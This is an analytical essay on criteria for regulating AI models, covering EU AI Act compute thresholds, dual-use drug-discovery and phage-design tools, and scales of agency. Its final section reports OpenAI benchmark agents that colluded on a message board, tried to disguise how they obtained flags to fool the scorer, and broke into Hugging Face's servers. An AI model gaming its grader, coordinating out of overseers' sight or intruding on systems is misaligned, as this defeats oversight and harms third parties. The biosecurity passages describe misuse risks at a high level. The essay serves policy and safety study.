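If a model meets the generality test, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is also at the frontier, the Act classifies it as posing "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights in the EU. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, in addition to the basic duties. The European Commission, the EU's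 executive, has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

### When is a model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This mostly describes breadth, because a model could meet the definition by doing many tasks it was trained on. The definition sets no number of tasks or standard of competence. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a precise list of tasks was not feasible, because the models and their uses vary too much. Moës's 2022 proposal had depended on such a list.

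The Commission chose an indirect measure. It generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication, and 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

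where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. The factor of 6 arises because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The Commission based the 10²³ FLOP threshold on eight models of around a billion parameters. One with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10²³. The draft guidelines had suggested 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the models below 10²³ in its earlier examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

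GPT-2 would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the text OpenAI had collected for it. GPT-3, trained on about 300 billion tokens, used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator applying this rule in 2020 would therefore have started with GPT-3, which would have been early enough to address present hazards but late for forecasting. By mid-2025, at least 201 models had reached this level and another 126 might have, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the technology news site The Stack.

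The compute figure is only an indication, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose because its task is so narrow. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute doesn't meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor images from text. A model below 10²³ FLOP can still qualify if it does a wide range of tasks well. Breadth therefore decides the hard cases, but most companies can rely on the compute figure without having to argue about breadth.

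### The frontier test and its exceptions

A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission takes this threshold to rise as the best models improve.

A company can't apply that definition before it has trained the model, and perhaps not even then. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges that a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after its release. Article 51 therefore presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips before a large training run, so they may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

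The provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results, forecasts of results, or details of the model's design and data. It bears the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid classification by citing its safeguards. This seems right, since classification is partly meant to make providers maintain safeguards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, and the numbers of business and individual users. An item on benchmarks and evaluations covers the model's autonomy, how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it can learn new ones, and what tools it has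 access to. This item therefore contains rough versions of breadth, generality and agency, but the annex sets no minimum level of autonomy and no weights for the criteria.

Autonomy has already come up in enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel, whose members took office in June 2026, contributed questions to official requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which the companies' models had breached containment. A regulator can ask such questions about models that came under its authority because of their training compute, which does not measure how autonomously they act.

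### Two models on either side of the line

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek released V3 that December. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
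| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |

The compute estimate for V3 depends on which parameters P counts. Compute should reflect the operations that the chips perform, and the Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. V3 uses only some of its parameters on each token, so counting all 671 billion would overstate its compute, giving 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

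The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours for V3. For a model trained on similar chips, the Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the estimate for V3 is about 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold.

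By DeepSeek's own measurements, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it reported, with less than a tenth of the compute. Two models of similar ability should be on the same side of the frontier, wherever one puts it at the end of 2024, but the presumption covers Llama and not V3. One could argue that neither was at the frontier because neither matched OpenAI's o1. In that case the presumption wrongly covers Llama, and Meta could try to rebut it. If both were at the frontier, the presumption should have covered V3 too, and only a decision by the Commission could bring it in.

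Training compute measures how much computation a developer put into training a model. It is a fair guide to capability among models trained with similar methods at about the same time, but V3 shows how quickly it becomes unreliable when the methods differ.

### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments defined frontier AI without a numerical threshold. Their declaration covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", as well as narrow AI with capabilities that could cause harm. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities makes almost the same comparison, but only for general-purpose models.

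California and New York set fixed compute thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites that order as a leading example of a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below both American ones.

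A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the following median forecasts of the total number of models above each threshold released by the end of each year. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the figures before 2028 are calculated backwards from the paper's growth rates.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
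| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The number of new models above the European line also rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Suppose a law covered any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If the largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵, and the law would cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest run a year later would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be about 4 × 10²⁵, and the law would no longer cover a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. The number of models covered would depend mainly on how many companies kept up with the leader.

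A threshold that moves with the frontier, like any measure of closeness to the frontier, suits forecasting better than controlling present hazards. A fixed level of capability would work better for hazards, but a fixed amount of compute doesn't correspond to one, because training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, a level of capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in 2026. So a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing some that are as capable as the models it was written for.

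The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that there is no automatic formula for this and mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it would exclude many models behind the frontier, but would leave models like V3 even further below the threshold.

The threshold has not changed so far. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

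### Is compute good enough?

The main argument for compute is that a company can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a mechanism for pausing AI development, values compute because it lets governments intervene before dangerous capabilities emerge, and proposes using capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a high threshold keeps the burden low, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument is less persuasive if a fixed threshold comes to cover 165 models.

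Crude thresholds are also normal in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares them with American banking law, which requires extra scrutiny of banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Some smaller banks are surely riskier than some larger ones, but regulators can measure assets, and the biggest banks are a sensible place to start.

Rebuttal and designation make the EU's threshold easier to defend than a bare number, but rebuttal works better than designation. A company that thinks its model was unfairly included has the information and the motive to object. The developer of a capable model below the threshold has little reason to volunteer it, so officials or the scientific panel have to notice it. The EU also relies on companies' own compute figures, and the guidelines accept an error of 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could be slightly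 over the threshold.

Developers can also get more capability out of a given amount of counted compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation when the model answers. The Commission's rules address some of this by counting the compute that produced any existing weights a developer builds on. They also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away.

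Distillation mostly falls outside these rules because they don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

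Computation at the time of use is a larger gap, since the EU threshold doesn't count it at all. One estimate suggests that reasoning improves a model's performance about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would. If so, a reasoning model built on V3 could perform like a model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't govern what happens after training. This is a fair judgement, and it supports keeping the threshold but giving designation more weight.

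*The Closing Window* (2026) sets a more demanding condition, that models trainable below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. A threshold based on general capability can't ensure this for narrow systems, which may be dangerous in one field with very little training. The AI Act regulates many narrow systems separately, by their use. For example, it has special rules for AI in medical devices and hiring, and from 2 December 2026 it bans tools for making intimate images of people without their consent.

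Rules of this kind work when legislators can name the harmful use in advance. Models trained on biological data are harder to classify. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) counted a biology model with a broad range of uses as general-purpose. But a model that outputs only molecular sequences would not meet the criterion the Commission adopted a year later.

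## Drug-discovery and genome-design models: danger without generality or agency

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover a program that only designs molecules, yet such a program can propose chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues demonstrated this in 2022. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that builds machine-learning models for drug discovery. The organisers of a Swiss conference on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how someone could misuse its technology, a question its staff had never considered. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the resulting paper, reproduces the start of it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

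The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and other models predict how each would behave in the body. A molecule's score normally rises with its predicted effect on a disease and falls with its predicted toxicity, and the program moves towards molecules that score well. Urbina and colleagues made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents ever made, and many other known chemical weapons. The program also proposed many new molecules that were predicted to be more toxic than publicly known agents.

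Nobody made any of these molecules (King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). The toxicity predictions for the new ones are also weaker evidence than they look, because the program searched for whatever the toxicity model rated highly and so would have found that model's mistakes along with real poisons. The known weapons in the output are better evidence because their toxicity is not in doubt.

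von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment made an attack much more likely. It doesn't change the fact that a commercial tool for finding medicines had this ability and that its makers hadn't noticed.

Urbina and colleagues published so that other drug-discovery companies would notice. They left out the details of the method, a Swiss government laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Their recommendations, as listed by King's College London, include better ethical training for scientists, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and letting outsiders use a model through an online service while the developer keeps the code. Ekins later asked whether they should have published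 at all.

MegaSyn would have rated low on three of the four criteria. It was recent, but it resembled open-source software that was already easy to get. It also needed far less computing power than frontier models. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the experiment ran on a 2015 Mac with open data. Its breadth was minimal, since it could only design molecules. It showed no generality, because the harmful task was its usual task with part of the score reversed. It had almost no agency, as it only optimised a score that people gave it, returned a list and stopped.

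None of the four criteria would have singled out the program. A reviewer could have found the problem by considering consequences and asking what the program would produce if its user wanted something harmful.

### From proposed molecules to working genomes

The 2022 experiment produced only a list on a computer, but in September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported AI-designed viruses that worked in the laboratory. *Science News* covered the study before peer review in *AI generated its first working genome*, and *Science* published it in August 2026. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn to continue a DNA sequence much as GPT-2 learned to continue a text. The models wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect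 bacteria.

Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*, a Swiss news report, says that the team chose 302 designs from thousands to test. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they built 285, of which 16 produced phages that could reproduce and kill bacteria. Some of the 16 did better than the natural phage used as the template, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to it. Such phages could be useful in medicine, where antibiotic resistance is a growing problem.

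As a precaution, the researchers worked with a harmless strain of bacteria. Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* reports that they also left out of the training data any viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

Evo is broader than MegaSyn because it was trained on DNA from every kind of organism and can be adapted to different design tasks, but its breadth is limited to biology. It can't plan an experiment or order supplies, and skilled people have to build and test the sequences it generates.

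This dependence is why some experts think the immediate danger is small. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo rates the risk below that of ordinary language models, since a laboratory has to test the designs one by one and most of them fail. Simon Jackson, who works on phage therapy, adds that half the working phages had acquired mutations, so natural evolution probably helped to finish the designs. The success rate was low, at 16 in 285 (under 6%), but nobody had reported a working genome written by generative AI before, so the study is much more useful for forecasting than as evidence of a present hazard.

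Anyone who wants to turn a design into a virus or a protein needs physical DNA, which companies make to order. Many of them voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether open-source protein-design software could rewrite harmful proteins so that the checks missed them. Thousands of rewritten versions got through. The team then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep their original function.

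A rewritten protein that gets past a filter may no longer work, so it is not necessarily dangerous. Even so, existing narrow tools had weakened a safeguard in daily use, and the defenders were lucky to find the problem themselves. In a commentary on the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for the law to require screening of DNA orders, according to Xinhua.

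### How many such tools are there?

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed biological AI tools. The researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, in eight categories such as protein engineering and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of their category, then assessed 57 of these for what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

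RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight) were open source.

These ratings are expert judgements about potential, not records of actual misuse, and they come from a single survey of a fast-changing field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 1,107 tools and reports that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear.

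The index did use one of the four criteria, since it looked for tools at the frontier, but it measured the frontier separately in each category. Someone who started with the most capable AI models overall would miss a program that is the world's best at predicting one property of viruses.

Training compute is no better as a starting point. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* expresses doubt that compute is a good proxy for the risk of these tools, and Zakaria notes that researchers can build many of them with modest computing power and open data. GovAI also points out that a fairly large number of research groups in different countries make them, while a handful of companies make the leading language models, so voluntary agreements among developers of biological tools are less likely to succeed.

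Even within biology, generality can be a misleading criterion. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks, and that the large models struggle with cases very different from their training data. A search that favoured generality would find the weaker tools for those tasks first.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

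In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, drew a distinction that many people in the field now use. Sandbrink argues that language models mainly widen access. They can gather scattered knowledge, explain it to beginners and help when an experiment fails, so more people may be able to do what experts already can. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or organisms, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that a skilled group could cause. With both, more people might be able to cause harm on that scale.

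We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 100 experts could each cause at most 1 unit of harm without design tools and at most 5 units with them. Suppose also that language models would make 200 novices as capable as the experts are without design tools.

| Technology available | Experts | Novices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Language models only | 100 | 200 | 300 |
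| Design tools only | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Both, but novices can't use the design tools | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Both, and novices can use the design tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The totals measure what people could do, and very few of them would want to do it. Different numbers would also change the order of the rows. If language models helped 1,000 novices, for example, they would matter more than the design tools. Whatever the numbers, though, design tools raise the total even without a general model, as long as some experts might misuse them, and the total jumps if general models let novices operate the specialist tools.

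Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023. A year and a half later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024) still found the research immature and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. The phage and screening results came after that review. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) likewise describes current biological models as limited in how accurately they can predict how a pathogen causes disease. The ceiling may therefore have risen less than the number of new tools suggests.

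The distinction is not strict. Sandbrink notes that design tools could also widen access if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and that language models adapted to biological data might one day become the best design tools.

### Do narrow tools matter without general models?

One could accept all this and still think narrow tools are a minor concern until general models let novices use them. Few people have the skill to use a design tool, and most of them have no wish to hurt anyone. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, and García Ojalvo's comparison with language models also supports this view. On this view, Urbina's experiment was alarming only because anyone might soon be able to repeat it.

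The best test of what novices can do with a general model is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for work relevant to biological weapons. All participants could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

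Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. Participants with models did get further in the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both no effect and a reduction in success.

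So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. We can reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but not that they gave no help.

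The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real group would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because people could connect language models to specialist tools, which the trial did not test.

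General models help novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across biology benchmarks. On one benchmark of long virology questions, however, novices with and without access did about equally well.

The contrast between the two studies bears on the objection. Novices gained most in computer work, the kind needed to operate a design tool, but the trial found little benefit in the laboratory work needed to build and test a design. General models may therefore give many more people access to designs before they give them the ability to make them.

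Software agents could further reduce the need for a skilled user, because they can plan steps and use other programs. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools that contribute to biological design and engineering, especially when agents use them. Zakaria argues that the risk changes fundamentally when developers connect design tools to general models or build them into agents. But running a tool is easier than recognising whether its output is good, and the novices in Hong's trial often received wrong answers from the models.

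Sandbrink suggests that agents might also reduce the number of people a weapons programme needs. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. A small group could need fewer people if agents did much of the scientific work and directed laboratory robots. Sandbrink expected this only in the longer term, and an agent that could operate design software might still be unable to run a laboratory.

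The objection is partly right, because the number of people who can use a narrow tool matters a great deal and general models may increase it. But it leaves out users who are already skilled, such as scientists in a state weapons programme, who would not need a chatbot to explain the software. Sandbrink points out that governments have often found biological weapons unattractive because their effects were hard to predict, and that better design tools could change that.

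Waiting for general models to improve would also be a mistake because developers can't recall an open-source tool. If a Red-rated tool is already public when agents learn to use it well, restricting it will achieve little. RAND has since proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they include protecting biological tools and datasets and tightening controls on the leading AI companies. Those companies' existing biological-risk thresholds apply only to their own models, so they can't restrict biological tools that others release.

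MegaSyn shows that a model can deserve safety attention without being general or agent-like. It had almost no generality or agency, yet it proposed known chemical weapons on an old computer after only a change to its scoring. It remains plausible that generality and agency multiply the danger of such tools. So far the evidence concerns generality more than agency. General models help novices with biology tasks on a computer, but the trial found little benefit in the laboratory.

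## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: what agency adds to risk

In the 2020 exchange about GPT-2, George thought "agent-like" was too vague to be a useful criterion, and people still use the word "agent" inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, traces the inconsistency back to the 1970s and also finds it in leading companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that answers customers' emails by taking a language model through the same five steps every time might be an agent by OpenAI's definition, but not by Anthropic's.

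However, a vague word can cover several properties that are clear enough to assess one at a time. "Big" is vague when applied to a company, but its revenue and number of employees can each be measured. Several researchers have tried to divide agency into clearer properties like these.

### Four scales for one word

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of AI agents published between 1995 and 2024 and drew four properties from them: autonomy, generality, efficacy (how far a system can affect its environment) and goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue). Each property has six levels. The generality levels run from no tasks to all human cognitive tasks. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The table summarises the levels for autonomy and goal complexity.

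| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, while a person directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
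| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing it outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also creates its own goals and interprets vague ones |

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters. A simulated environment is closed and often resettable. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

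| Environment | Only observes | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once a system can do more than observe, each step down or to the right adds one point, so impact and environment are interchangeable in the matrix. A program with complete control of a simulated world therefore gets E.3, the same as a robot that can make only small changes to the real one, even though the program can't hurt anyone while the simulation stays closed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting.

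They use the four scales to give each system a profile.

| Property | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo is strongly goal-directed, since it chooses every move to increase its chance of winning, and it has the same autonomy rating as Claude with tools. It is harmless because it can only place stones on a Go board. It can't change the rules or form a goal outside the game, and becoming better at Go wouldn't make it more dangerous. It is rated only E.1 because nothing outside the game depends on what it does. That reason is sound, though a program that completely masters its simulated environment might arguably deserve E.3.

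The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy in the table, although it can only drive. A mistake can kill someone, but the damage is usually confined to one stretch of road. So a high agency rating indicates that a system needs close supervision, but not how widely it could do harm.

### What remains disputed

Lassiter and Bent use the dimensions of environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time). Environmental interaction, autonomy and goal-directed behaviour roughly match efficacy, autonomy and goal complexity. Lassiter and Bent add learning and temporal coherence, and leave out generality.

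The choice affects how systems compare. A chatbot that can discuss anything but forgets each conversation would get credit for its range under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, but lose marks for forgetting under Lassiter and Bent's. Researchers also disagree about which properties a system must have to count as an agent. Some philosophers think agency requires beliefs and desires, but neither scheme requires them. Safety researchers can leave that question open, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the program responsible has beliefs or desires.

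Some components of agency are easy to measure. Lassiter and Bent describe an index of skill with tools that gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with ten opportunities that chooses well six times, misuses a tool twice and overlooks a better one twice scores (6 − 2 − 1)/10 = 0.3. The index measures only competence, so an agent that used the right tools to break into a hospital's records would get full marks.

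### Time horizons

Goal complexity is harder to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the length of the tasks that a system can complete, judged by how long people need for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this as a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

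p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))).

Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 would succeed at about 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and about 20% of tasks that take them four hours. The horizon refers to human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

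| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The last two appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures in the table are not exactly comparable.

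METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks near that length, and few of METR's tasks take people that long. As a result, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours.

The time horizon is only a rough measure of goal complexity. Translating a long manual might take a person a week without involving any difficult subgoals, while a short negotiation can involve several conflicting ones. The horizon also describes one system working on an assigned task, so it doesn't cover cases like that of July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on goals that nobody had set.

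### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gave an agent a program with a known flaw and instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. An agent here is one running copy of a model, with its own task and tools.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what happened. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

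Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of them can't be solved by exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead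 they spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained them.

The agents worked together much as a large team of people might. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A few coordinators pressured agents that had little computing budget left, arguing that those agents had nothing to lose. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them.

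On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, the public repository of AI models and datasets. The next day agents broke into the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all. Early on 12 July many stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

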